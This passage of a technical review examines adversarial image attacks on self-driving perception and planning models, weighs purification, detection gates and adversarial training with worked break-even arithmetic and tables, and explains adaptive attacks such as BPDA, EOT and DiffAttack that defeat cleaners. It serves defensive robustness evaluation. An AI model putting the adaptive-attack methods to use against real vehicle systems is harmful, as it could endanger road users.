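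The case for corrective words over masking is also weak. Peng and colleagues report an average of 44.99 for corrective words and 44.80 for masking, over clean scenes and four strengths of attack. But the average for corrective words includes a figure of 46.83 for the weakest attack, which is 45.71 in their main results. With the lower figure, the average falls to 44.77, slightly below the average for masking.

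On the driving images, the three-way sorting had an accuracy of 71.89% and an F1 score of 73.94%, a measure that balances missed detections against false ones. Peng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the weakest attacks, which leave images looking much like clean ones. The system processed 0.46 frames a second without the corrective words and 0.44 with them, so most of the delay comes from elsewhere in the system. Even so, an answer every 2.3 seconds is too slow for steering. The system was also scored on its answers about a scene, and those scores cannot show whether a planned path would improve.

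### How a gate changes the break-even point

The invented errors used earlier show what a gate could do for a planned path. Cleaning raises the error on a clean frame from 0.70 to 0.75 metres, so c = 0.05, and lowers it on an attacked frame from 2.0 to 1.0 metres, so b = 1.0. Let α be the false-alarm rate and β the share of attacked frames that the gate detects. With α = 5% and β = 90%,

clean error = 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.7025 metres,

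attacked error = 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1 metres.

For a share p of attacked frames, the earlier break-even rule becomes p·β·b > (1 − p)·α·c, which gives

p > αc / (αc + βb) = 0.0025 / 0.9025, or about 0.28%.

That is ten seconds in an hour of driving, compared with nearly three minutes when the system cleans every frame. At the new break-even point, about 95% of the flagged frames have not been attacked. Cleaning them is worthwhile because one successful repair removes twenty times as much error as one false alarm adds.

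With 1% of frames attacked, the gate lowers the mean error from 0.713 to 0.706 metres, whereas cleaning every frame would raise it. Cleaning every frame is better only when more than about 32% of frames are attacked, because the attacked frames that the gate misses then add more error than the gate avoids by leaving clean frames alone.

The next table combines the invented path errors with detection rates from real tests. The traffic-sign detector is the feature-map version described earlier.

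| Gate | False alarms | Detected | Clean error | Attacked error | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every frame cleaned | 100% | 100% | 0.750 m | 1.00 m | 4.8% |
| Invented example | 5% | 90% | 0.7025 m | 1.10 m | 0.28% |
| Hussain and Hong, square attack | 9.4% | 93.1% | 0.705 m | 1.07 m | 0.50% |
| Traffic-sign feature maps, largest budget | 70% | 100% | 0.735 m | 1.00 m | 3.4% |

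These figures assume that cleaning does no more harm to falsely flagged frames than to other clean frames. This is doubtful when the detector uses reconstruction error, because it flags the images that the autoencoder rebuilds worst. If the same autoencoder also cleans them, it will tend to damage them more than average. If cleaning adds 0.5 metres of error to each falsely flagged frame, the clean error rises to 0.725 metres and the break-even share to 2.7%. In the worst case, all the error that cleaning would add across clean frames falls on the 5% that are flagged, adding 1 metre to each. The clean error is then 0.75 metres, the same as if the system had cleaned every frame.

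An attacker can also avoid the gate by choosing perturbations that keep the score low. The clean error stays at 0.7025 metres, but the protection disappears:

| Detected | Attacked error | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 m | 0.28% |
| 50% | 1.50 m | 0.50% |
| 10% | 1.90 m | 2.4% |
| 5% | 1.95 m | 4.8% |
| 0% | 2.00 m | None |

At a detection rate of 5%, the gate flags attacked and clean frames equally often, so it does no better than choosing frames at random. At 0%, the cleaner receives no attacked frames and only adds error to clean ones. Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, so AD2's perfect score doesn't show how far its detection rate could fall if the attacker knew about it.

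Staying below the threshold may force the attacker to use a weaker perturbation. Suppose the strongest one that escapes detection causes an error of 1.3 metres instead of 2.0. An attacker would prefer it to the stronger attack, whose error the gate reduces to 1.1 metres on average, so the error to plan for is 1.3 metres. Engineers can reduce this error by lowering the threshold, which catches more perturbations but causes more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the clean error would be 0.71 metres if the flagged frames were typical, and more if they were the ones the cleaner handles worst.

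## Measured results on driving models, against filters and adversarial training

The path errors in these examples are invented because few researchers have measured real ones. Published tests on driving models cover cleaners much less thoroughly than simple filters and adversarial training, which trains the driving model itself on attacked images.

### Steering models in 2020

In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran five attacks on three networks that predict a steering angle from one front-camera image. The networks were DAVE-2, Epoch (an entry in a public driving competition) and VGG16 (an image classifier, given a new output layer). Angles ranged from −1 to 1, and an attack succeeded if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3. On clean images, the networks had root-mean-square errors (RMSE) of 0.091 to 0.106,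 compared with 0.207 for always steering straight ahead.

Deng and colleagues did not test denoisers. They argued that a denoiser has to transform the image, and that transformations a classifier tolerates, such as rotation, cause large errors in the predicted steering angle. Their argument is too broad, because a denoiser that subtracts an estimated perturbation does not move the road within the image.

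Feature squeezing, one of the defences tested, runs the driving model on the original image and on a copy passed through simple filters. It raises an alarm if the two predicted steering angles differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it detected 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images. At 0.01, it detected nearly every attack but flagged 40% of clean images. Another defence monitored the car's graphics processor for signs that malware was computing perturbations. Two of the attacks raised memory use by about 50% on Epoch, but a perturbation prepared in advance barely increased it.

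Adversarial training had little effect on accuracy on clean images and gave little protection against most attacks. It changed the RMSE on clean images by between −13% and +10%, depending on the network and the training attack. The weakest attack, an iterated version of FGSM, succeeded less often afterwards (39% instead of 59% on Epoch, at best). The other four still succeeded at least 89% of the time on all three networks. This gap is partly due to the size of the perturbations. The FGSM attack had a stated limit of 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Even if that limit applied to each of its five steps, the attack could change a colour value by at most 0.05. AdvGAN, which trains a network to generate perturbations, could change it by 0.3.

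The way they trained probably matters too. Adversarial training in its standard form solves

min over θ of the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum means computing a new attack against the current weights at every step. Deng and colleagues instead added a fixed set of attacked images to the training data. A network can learn to resist those perturbations and still be open to new ones that target its new weights.

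They also found that perturbations rarely transferred between steering models. An attack computed on one network succeeded on another only 4% of the time on average, and 30% at most. Testing a retrained model with perturbations made for the original may therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Cleaning images for OpenPilot's distance estimate

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues cleaned images for Supercombo, the network in OpenPilot that finds lane lines, plans control outputs and estimates the distance to the car ahead. They used recorded drives from the Comma2k19 dataset and let each attack change only the part of the frame that shows the car ahead. One attack, Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Another, CAP-Attack, was designed against adaptive cruise control. It carries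 its perturbation from one frame to the next and adjusts it as the car moves.

Each error below is the average difference, in metres, between the model's distance estimate on the altered frame and its estimate on the original. A positive error means the car ahead seems farther away in the altered frame. Randomization resizes the image, pads it or adds noise to it at random.

| Disturbance | Cleaning | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
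|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Random noise | Median blur | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.89 | −1.89 |
| Random noise | Fewer colour levels | 1.66 | −0.53 | −2.33 | −2.57 |
| Random noise | Randomization | 4.51 | −0.21 | −11.44 | −24.18 |
| Random noise | DiffPIR | −1.06 | −1.33 | −4.32 | −5.27 |
| Auto-PGD | None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Auto-PGD | Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
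| Auto-PGD | Fewer colour levels | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Auto-PGD | Randomization | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Auto-PGD | DiffPIR | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| FGSM | None | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| FGSM | DiffPIR | 6.60 | −1.06 | −3.31 | −5.03 |
| CAP-Attack | None | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| CAP-Attack | DiffPIR | 8.42 | −0.67 | −2.65 | −4.08 |

The attacks do the most damage at close range, where the car ahead gives the attacker more pixels to change. A car 10 metres away covers 64 times as many pixels as the same car at 80 metres. Overestimating the distance is also most dangerous at close range. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes closed-loop tests of OpenPilot in which a car running on altered images keeps approaching the vehicle ahead. Once the gap is down to about two metres,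 the camera system can't detect that vehicle.

Chen and colleagues don't report distance errors for clean frames that have been through the cleaning methods. The rows for random noise are a rough substitute, because the noise hardly changed the undefended model's average estimate. Positive and negative errors can cancel, so the typical error is at least as large as the size of the average and may be larger. Median blur's average error of −0.02 metres therefore doesn't establish that the model's estimates were accurate.

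Within 20 metres, randomization reduces the error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.04 metres. It causes an error of 4.51 metres at that range under harmless noise, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the defence. At every range, its errors are almost the same with and without an attack. If the cars sit in the middle of each range on average, Supercombo with randomization places cars at 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres at about 15, 30, 39 and 46 metres. Randomization seems to destroy much of the information about distance along with the perturbation, which pulls the model's estimates towards a middle distance.

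DiffPIR, the diffusion-based cleaner, shows a milder version of the same problem. Beyond 20 metres, its errors differ little between noise and attacks, so they come mostly from its own bias towards placing cars too close. Under noise, that bias grows fourfold between the 20–40 metre and 60–80 metre ranges. A constant error in the car's apparent width would make it grow about 5.4-fold, since distance errors rise with the square of the distance. Within 20 metres, DiffPIR removes only part of the attack. The error after cleaning is about 6 metres higher under Auto-PGD than under noise, and 9.5 metres higher under CAP-Attack.

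Whether DiffPIR is worth using would therefore depend on how far away the other car is. If we take the absolute value of each average as the error and use noise as a substitute for clean frames, the break-even share of attacked frames under the earlier rule is about 2.5% within 20 metres and about 52% at 60 to 80 metres. Cleaning only when the car ahead is close might work better, but the system would need to get the distance from something other than the camera image, such as radar, because the attack makes a close car look distant.

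Chen and colleagues ran the same cleaners on stop signs, with the object detector YOLOv8. DiffPIR raised mean average precision from 70.5% to 99.5% under random noise and from 72.7% to 97.8% under FGSM. DiffPIR had shifted distance estimates by metres, but it restored sign detection almost completely, which fits the earlier argument that image errors alter a continuous output more easily than a label. The attacks on signs were weak, though. Auto-PGD did less harm than random noise, leaving mean average precision at 95.1%.

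They describe no attack computed through a filter or DiffPIR, so all of these results are best read as results against defence-unaware attacks. The filters took about 20 milliseconds per frame. At 20 frames a second, that leaves 30 milliseconds for the driving model. DiffPIR took one to two seconds per frame.

### Retraining the same model on attacked frames

Chen and colleagues also retrained Supercombo on 9,600 attacked frames, either all from a single attack or in equal parts from all four disturbances. They tested each single-attack model on frames prepared with the other attacks. The table gives average errors in metres for cars within 20 metres.

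| Trained on | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 | 29.62 |
| Random noise | – | 4.21 | 7.43 | 5.90 |
| FGSM | −0.06 | – | 16.83 | 12.51 |
| Auto-PGD | −0.09 | 2.92 | – | 6.50 |
| CAP-Attack | 0.18 | 3.31 | 7.78 | – |
| All four | 0.25 | 4.17 | 5.84 | 4.89 |

At close range, the model trained on all four did nearly as well as DiffPIR against Auto-PGD and better against the other two attacks. It also needs no extra time per frame. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is straightforward and effective.

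The row for random noise casts doubt on this. Noise contains no information about the model's gradient, yet training on it cut the Auto-PGD error by 78%, far more than training on FGSM did. Noise may have made the model less sensitive in general, or the attacks may have weakened because retraining changed the weights they were made for. Recomputing the attacks on each retrained model would show which explanation is right. Deng and colleagues' white-box attacks mostly kept succeeding after retraining, which is a reason to expect much larger errors from the recomputed attacks.

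The loss of accuracy on clean images is also uncertain. At 60 to 80 metres, the model trained on all four disturbances had an average error of −43.04 metres under random noise, which would place a car 70 metres away at 27 metres. Chen and colleagues see this as a trade-off for robustness at close range. However, the model's average errors at that distance were only 0.16 to 1.47 metres under the three attacks, and a general loss of accuracy at long range should have appeared there too. A few extreme frames or a misprint could be responsible. The figure matters because the noise test is the closest to ordinary driving.

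### Adversarial training of full planners

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* provides a harder test because its white-box attacker has access to the retrained model's gradients. The paper applies its method, MA²T, to UniAD and VAD, two planners made of linked modules that track vehicles, map the road, forecast motion and plan a path.

MA²T adds perturbations to the camera images and to the signals that pass between modules. It chooses them all together, using five steps of PGD to raise the sum of the modules' losses. Every 100 batches, it reweights the losses to favour modules whose loss is falling more slowly than average. In practice, the weights hardly moved from their starting value of 1. On UniAD, the weight for planning rose to 1.023 and the weight for mapping fell to 0.981, so the added perturbations probably account for most of the effect.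 Each pass through the training data took a day for UniAD, and the final version used three passes.

The measure is essentially average displacement error (ADE), in metres, over the next three seconds on nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded with six cameras. "FGSM training" and "PGD training" refer to ordinary adversarial training, which alters only the images.

| Planner and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
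|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, FGSM training | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.99 | 2.15 |
| UniAD, PGD training | 1.46 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| UniAD, MA²T | 1.28 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD, original | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD, FGSM training | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| VAD, PGD training | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| VAD, MA²T | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

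On UniAD, MA²T raised the error on clean images by 0.20 metres (19%) and cut the error under AutoAttack by 0.77 metres (30%). It therefore lowers the average error only if more than about 21% of frames are attacked (0.20/(0.77 + 0.20)). On VAD, it raised the clean error by 48% and cut the error under AutoAttack by only 0.11 metres, so about 76% of frames would have to be attacked to break even. Ordinary adversarial training made VAD worse on clean images and under all three of these attacks. The paper calls the loss of clean performance slight and claims that MA²T lowers VAD's error by 0.58 metres, but the largest reduction in its white-box results is 0.11 metres.

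Some of the VAD figures are hard to believe. The retrained planner has an error of 1.08 metres on clean images but only 0.89 under PGD, even though an attacker could cause a larger error by leaving the image unchanged. Its error falls further, to 0.73 and 0.72 metres, under perturbations transferred from the original VAD and from UniAD. An attack can improve a path by accident, but an average improvement of a third is very unlikely. There may have been a mistake in the clean test or the attacked tests, and if it was in the clean test, the 48% increase is unreliable too.

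The strength of the attacks is also unclear. The paper gives a perturbation budget of 0.2, which would be 51/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. But the training budget for images was 0.8, which would wipe out most of the picture on that scale, so the paper probably uses a different scale. The attacks took only five steps. When Bouzidi and colleagues varied the number of steps for DERAIL on the planner GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was 31.65% with five steps and 60.76% with fifty.

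The MA²T study also tested attacks that add perturbations between the model's modules. The most damaging attack chose every perturbation to disrupt the planned path. Under this attack, MA²T cut UniAD's error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 to 2.5 metres. An attacker who controls only the camera images can't directly change the signals between modules, so this attack is stronger than most real ones would be.

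Closed-loop tests in CARLA used one prepared perturbation for all images. The attack lowered VAD's driving score from 37.72 to 25.64. After retraining with MA²T, the score under attack was 35.39 according to the results table but 26.87 according to the text, so the defence restored either about 81% of the lost score or about 10%. UniAD lost only 1.51 points under attack without the defence, which left little to restore. The study gives no closed-loop score for the retrained planners on clean images.

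### Cleaners and path planners

No published study appears to put a reconstruction network before a path planner and measure ADE or a driving score on both clean and attacked images. Bouzidi and colleagues' filter tests don't include scores for clean images, and *DriveGuard* protects a network that doesn't plan a path. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tests preprocessing defences on a network that builds a road map for a planner, but against realistic changes to the scene rather than small pixel changes.

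Researchers have tested purification on a real vehicle, but with LiDAR instead of a camera. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) compares clean, attacked and purified laser scans from a 20-minute city drive. The network labels the points in each scan but does not plan the vehicle's driving. The reference labels are the network's own output on clean scans, so the test measures how well purification restores that output, not how accurate the output was originally.

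The next table compares the closest results. Each arrow runs from the result without the defence to the result with it. For Supercombo, frames with mild random noise stand in for clean ones.

| Model and measure | Defence | Clean images | Attacked images | Attack computed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercombo, distance error within 20 m | Median blur | 0.30 → −0.02 m | Auto-PGD: 34.45 → 25.57 m | Undefended model |
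| Supercombo, distance error within 20 m | DiffPIR | 0.30 → −1.06 m | Auto-PGD: 34.45 → 4.98 m | Undefended model |
| Supercombo, distance error at 60–80 m | DiffPIR | 0.14 → −5.27 m | Auto-PGD: 8.49 → −3.77 m | Undefended model |
| Supercombo, distance error within 20 m | Retraining on four disturbances | 0.30 → 0.25 m | Auto-PGD: 34.45 → 5.84 m | Model before retraining |
| DiffusionDrive, driving score | Spatial smoothing | 0.93 → unknown | DERAIL: 0.39 → 0.62 | Undefended model |
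| UniAD, path error | MA²T | 1.08 → 1.28 m | AutoAttack: 2.55 → 1.78 m | Retrained model |
| VAD, path error | MA²T | 0.73 → 1.08 m | AutoAttack: 1.35 → 1.24 m | Retrained model |
| DAVE-2, steering | Retraining on FGSM images | RMSE 0.106 → 0.112 | AdvGAN success: 99.5% → 99.7% | Model with full access |
| Steering model on Audi's A2D2 data | AutoJoin | 8.07° → 6.79° | PGD accuracy: 51.1% → 81.1% | Ordinary steering model |

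The large improvements under attack mostly come from tests in which the attacker ignored the defence. Where the attacker had access to the retrained model, the gains were 0.77 metres for UniAD and 0.11 metres for VAD, and DAVE-2 gained nothing against AdvGAN. The models and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but a weak choice of attack would produce this pattern.

DiffPIR, a general image-restoration method, is the only reconstruction network in the table whose output the driving model receives. Chen and colleagues used it with a ready-made diffusion model and did not train it on attacked frames or through Supercombo. Its bias at long range therefore doesn't show how a cleaner trained with a loss on the planned path would perform.

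## Attacks that take the cleaning network into account

In the OpenPilot tests of DiffPIR, the attacks targeted only the driving model. An attacker who knows about the cleaning network can design a perturbation for both networks at once. The cleaning network g and the driving model f together form a new network, f(g(x)), with its own weaknesses, which a perturbation designed for f alone exploits only by chance.

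### A model with two features

Suppose a driving model reads two features, a and b, from each image and outputs a sideways position in metres:

f = a + 5b.

The output depends heavily on b, so engineers add a cleaner that sets b to zero. The attacker may move the input by at most 0.2 in Euclidean length, so √(δa² + δb²) ≤ 0.2.

Without the cleaner, f rises fastest in the direction (1, 5), whose length is √26, or about 5.1. An attack in that direction changes a by 0.039 and b by 0.196, which moves the output by 0.039 + 5 × 0.196 = 1.02 metres. The cleaner removes the change to b, so the same attack moves the output by only 0.04 metres. But the defended system computes f(g(x)) = a, so an adaptive attacker puts the whole allowed change into a.

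| Attack | Change to a | Change to b | Shift without cleaner | Shift with cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence-unaware | 0.039 | 0.196 | 1.02 m | 0.04 m |
| Adaptive | 0.200 | 0 | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |

The cleaning network removes 96% of the shift when the attacker doesn't know about it and 80% when the attacker does. The remaining shift is five times as large in the second case.

The cleaner also does harm when nobody attacks. Clean images have b near 0.1, so deleting b moves the output by 0.5 metres. If the undefended output was exactly right, that whole shift is error. An adaptive attacker who pushes a in the same direction then raises the error to 0.70 metres, compared with 1.02 metres without the cleaner. By the earlier break-even rule, cleaning every frame lowers the mean error only if attackers alter more than 61% of frames. Engineers could add the 0.5 metres back to the output,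 but if b varies between 0.05 and 0.15 on real roads, errors of up to 0.25 metres would remain.

A cleaner can even increase the largest error an attack can cause. Suppose that b is always twice a on clean images, and that the cleaner replaces b with 2a. Cleaning then leaves clean images unchanged, and it reduces the effect of the defence-unaware attack from 1.02 metres to 0.43. But the defended system computes a + 10a = 11a, so an adaptive attack can move its output by 2.2 metres.

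The chain rule also applies to real images, which have millions of colour values. To first order, a perturbation δ moves the output by J_f(g(x)) · J_g(x) · δ, where J_f and J_g are the Jacobians of the driving model and the cleaner. A cleaner that keeps the road scene intact must preserve the differences between one road and another, which an attacker can imitate. If a cleaner adds patterns that push the model towards the right answer, as Liao and colleagues' cleaner did, an attacker can search for inputs that make the added patterns push the model towards a wrong answer.

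### Attacking cleaners that hide or randomise gradients

If g is an ordinary network, an evaluator can run PGD on f(g(x)) without any special technique. Other cleaners give PGD no useful gradient, a problem called gradient masking. For example, a cleaner that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so PGD stops. But a value just below a rounding boundary jumps by 16 when the attacker raises it by 1, so the system is still vulnerable even though the usual attack fails.

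Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real cleaner when it computes the output, but substitutes a smooth function for the cleaner when it computes the gradient. Because a cleaner's output resembles its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function:

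∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must still use the real cleaner for the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was far weaker or failed completely.

For random cleaners, evaluators use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over k draws,

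(1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ f(g_i(x)),

where g_i is the cleaner with the i-th draw of its randomness. Averaging 25 independent draws cuts the noise in the gradient to a fifth. The averaging has to happen at every step of the attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, criticise an earlier test that ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, since averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one.

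Diffusion cleaners are both random and very deep. One run applies a large network dozens or hundreds of times, and ordinary differentiation would have to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) stores only the image produced by each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time, applying the chain rule to it and freeing its memory before moving on, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. The attack also has a second objective, which pushes the image at each stage of denoising away from the image at the matching stage of noising. This gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps, where the gradient from the classifier may have faded or exploded.

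Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, recommend differentiating through the whole cleaning process if memory allows, and otherwise compute the gradient through a version of the cleaner that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) continues this work with exact gradients for cleaners that are both iterative and random.

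Some results reveal that an attack has failed to find the system's weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one
- an attack without access to the model does more damage than one with full access
- random search finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget does not increase the damage
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images

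The retrained VAD planner in the previous section showed a related sign, because its path error was lower under PGD than on clean images.

### Re-evaluations of cleaners for image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The next table gives the accuracy of some cleaners from that study and later ones under an earlier attack ("before") and a stronger adaptive attack ("after").

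| Cleaner | Images and budget | Before | After | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, about 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.2% | 0% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP (diffusion) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.6% | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
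| DiffPure (diffusion) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.9% | Kang and colleagues |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 28.1% | Kang and colleagues |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one nearby. The paper argues that an attack through the whole system is too difficult because gradients vanish as they pass backwards through the model. BPDA avoids computing those gradients. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally "impossible", but EOT achieved it. Chen and colleagues' tests on OpenPilot included the same kind of randomisation.

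HGD, the cleaner that Liao and colleagues trained through a classifier, does not hide gradients from an attacker. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) therefore ran unmodified PGD through the cleaner and the classifier together. At a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier output any label they chose. Liao and colleagues had reported about 75% accuracy at that budget against attacks on the classifier alone. Athalye and Carlini argue that security against attackers who don't know about the defence is not useful, because any serious attacker would consider that one might be in place.

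MagNet failed in a similar way. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* reports that attacking the defended system took only slightly larger perturbations than attacking the undefended one. Existing attacks, without modification, also defeated APE-GAN, another reconstruction network, every time.

These results weaken MagNet's geometric argument that a cleaner returns a perturbed image to the surface of natural images. Athalye and colleagues tested the argument on Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce. They found that the generator itself can produce digits that mislead the classifier. A perfect cleaner would leave these digits unchanged. The real cleaner's imperfections gave some accidental protection, so their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

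By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defences they studied, although nearly all had come with an adaptive test. ME-Net, for example, drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers had attacked it using BPDA without averaging over the random choices. Averaging over 40 random choices cut accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. Some of the protection was real, because training on reconstructed images had made the classifier slightly robust.

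Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences, blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its designers measured 63.4% accuracy under an attack that didn't take the defence into account and about 57% under an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues treat such a small gap as a warning, since knowing about the defence should normally help the attacker much more. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence.

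Diffusion cleaners have kept more of their protection. Two independent re-evaluations found almost the same accuracy for DiffPure under attack on CIFAR-10, 46.88% (Kang and colleagues) and 46.84% (Lee and Kim). *ADBM* (2024), which used the full gradient and many random draws, reports 45.83% for DiffPure under attack and 90.49% on clean images. So under a strong attack limited per pixel, DiffPure still correctly classifies about half of the images it gets right when they are clean. Its accuracy under attack is close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for an adversarially trained classifier from 2018, which has no cleaner to slow it down. Cutting the denoising from 100 steps to 10, as a car might need to do for speed, lowered *ADBM*'s figures for DiffPure to 41.02% under attack and 84.77% on clean images.

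The choice of attack explains much of the earlier overestimate. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with averaged gradients. NADD's accuracy on ImageNet was also measured with AutoAttack, so it may also be lower under PGD with averaged gradients. One defence that Lee and Kim tested, SODEF, lowered accuracy under attack from 53.69% for the classifier alone to 49.28%. Adding the defence had created a weakness, as in the example where the cleaner replaced b with 2a.

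Researchers have since questioned even the remaining protection. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that a gradient attack on a diffusion-cleaned system works mainly by making the diffusion model itself produce misleading images. They also developed a low-frequency attack, which changes the image in broad, smooth patterns that a denoiser tends to keep. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), that attack reduced accuracy with two standard diffusion cleaners to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how far each colour value moves, so the 0.0% doesn't replace the 47% measured at 8/255, but it shows how much a robustness figure can depend on the chosen limit. *TARO* also presents a new diffusion cleaner that resists the attack better, though so far only its designers have reported this.

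Not every cleaner fails against these attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares cleaners that compress and then reconstruct an image. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA, which is the usual pattern of gradient masking. Another, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, stayed robust, and attacks that used its true gradients were usually the most effective or nearly so. This is better evidence of real protection, although at a perturbation limit of 16/255 a substitute gradient sometimes worked better than the true one.

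The same weakness appears outside ordinary classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests cleaners for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% under an attack that ignored the compression and 8.3% under an adaptive attack. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. On clean pages, the two methods lowered accuracy by 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points. The tests used only 60 pages, so each accuracy is uncertain by 7 to 12 points, but the drops from non-adaptive to adaptive attacks are much larger.

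### What defenders reply

Cleaners that add random noise are partly protected because, as their designers argue, an attacker can't fit a perturbation to noise that hasn't been drawn yet. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the random draws in advance, and concluded that diffusion cleaners get their robustness mainly from randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. If so, the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the draws and not finding a perturbation that works for most of them.

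*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging gradients also has limits, because different random draws can require conflicting changes to the image, and the average gradient may then work poorly against all of them. Its attack concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit. A test that uses plain averaging may therefore still overestimate the robustness of a random cleaner.

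Tests also tend to clean each attacked image only once, as *DiffBreak* points out, whereas an attacker may get many tries. If a perturbation succeeds on a fraction q of the noise draws, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a car that cleans 20 frames a second with new noise each time, even a 5% success rate per frame gives a 64% chance of at least one bad output in any given second. One bad frame may do little harm if the controller smooths the path over time, but designers would have to show this by testing sequences of frames. They would also have to increase the number of averaged draws until the attack stops improving, and report a second result for an attacker who knows the draws.

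*PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids the problem of secret noise by using a deterministic cleaner. It tests this cleaner against an attacker who knows even the seed of the random number generator, but the attack relies on BPDA, which Lee and Kim found much weaker than direct gradients on other cleaners. DISCO, for example, kept 47% accuracy under BPDA and 0% under the direct attack.

Adversarial training of the cleaner is a more promising reply. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* keeps the classifier fixed and trains the cleaner g to minimise the average of

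max L(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(g(x), x), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first term uses a new attack computed through the current cleaner at every training step. The second measures how much the cleaner changes a clean image, and is included because training on the first alone could lower accuracy on clean images. The next table shows accuracy on handwritten digits. All attacks in the table had full access to the defended system, and PGD had a budget of 0.3.

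| Defence | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Defense-GAN | 92.2% | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Adversarially trained cleaner | 99.1% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

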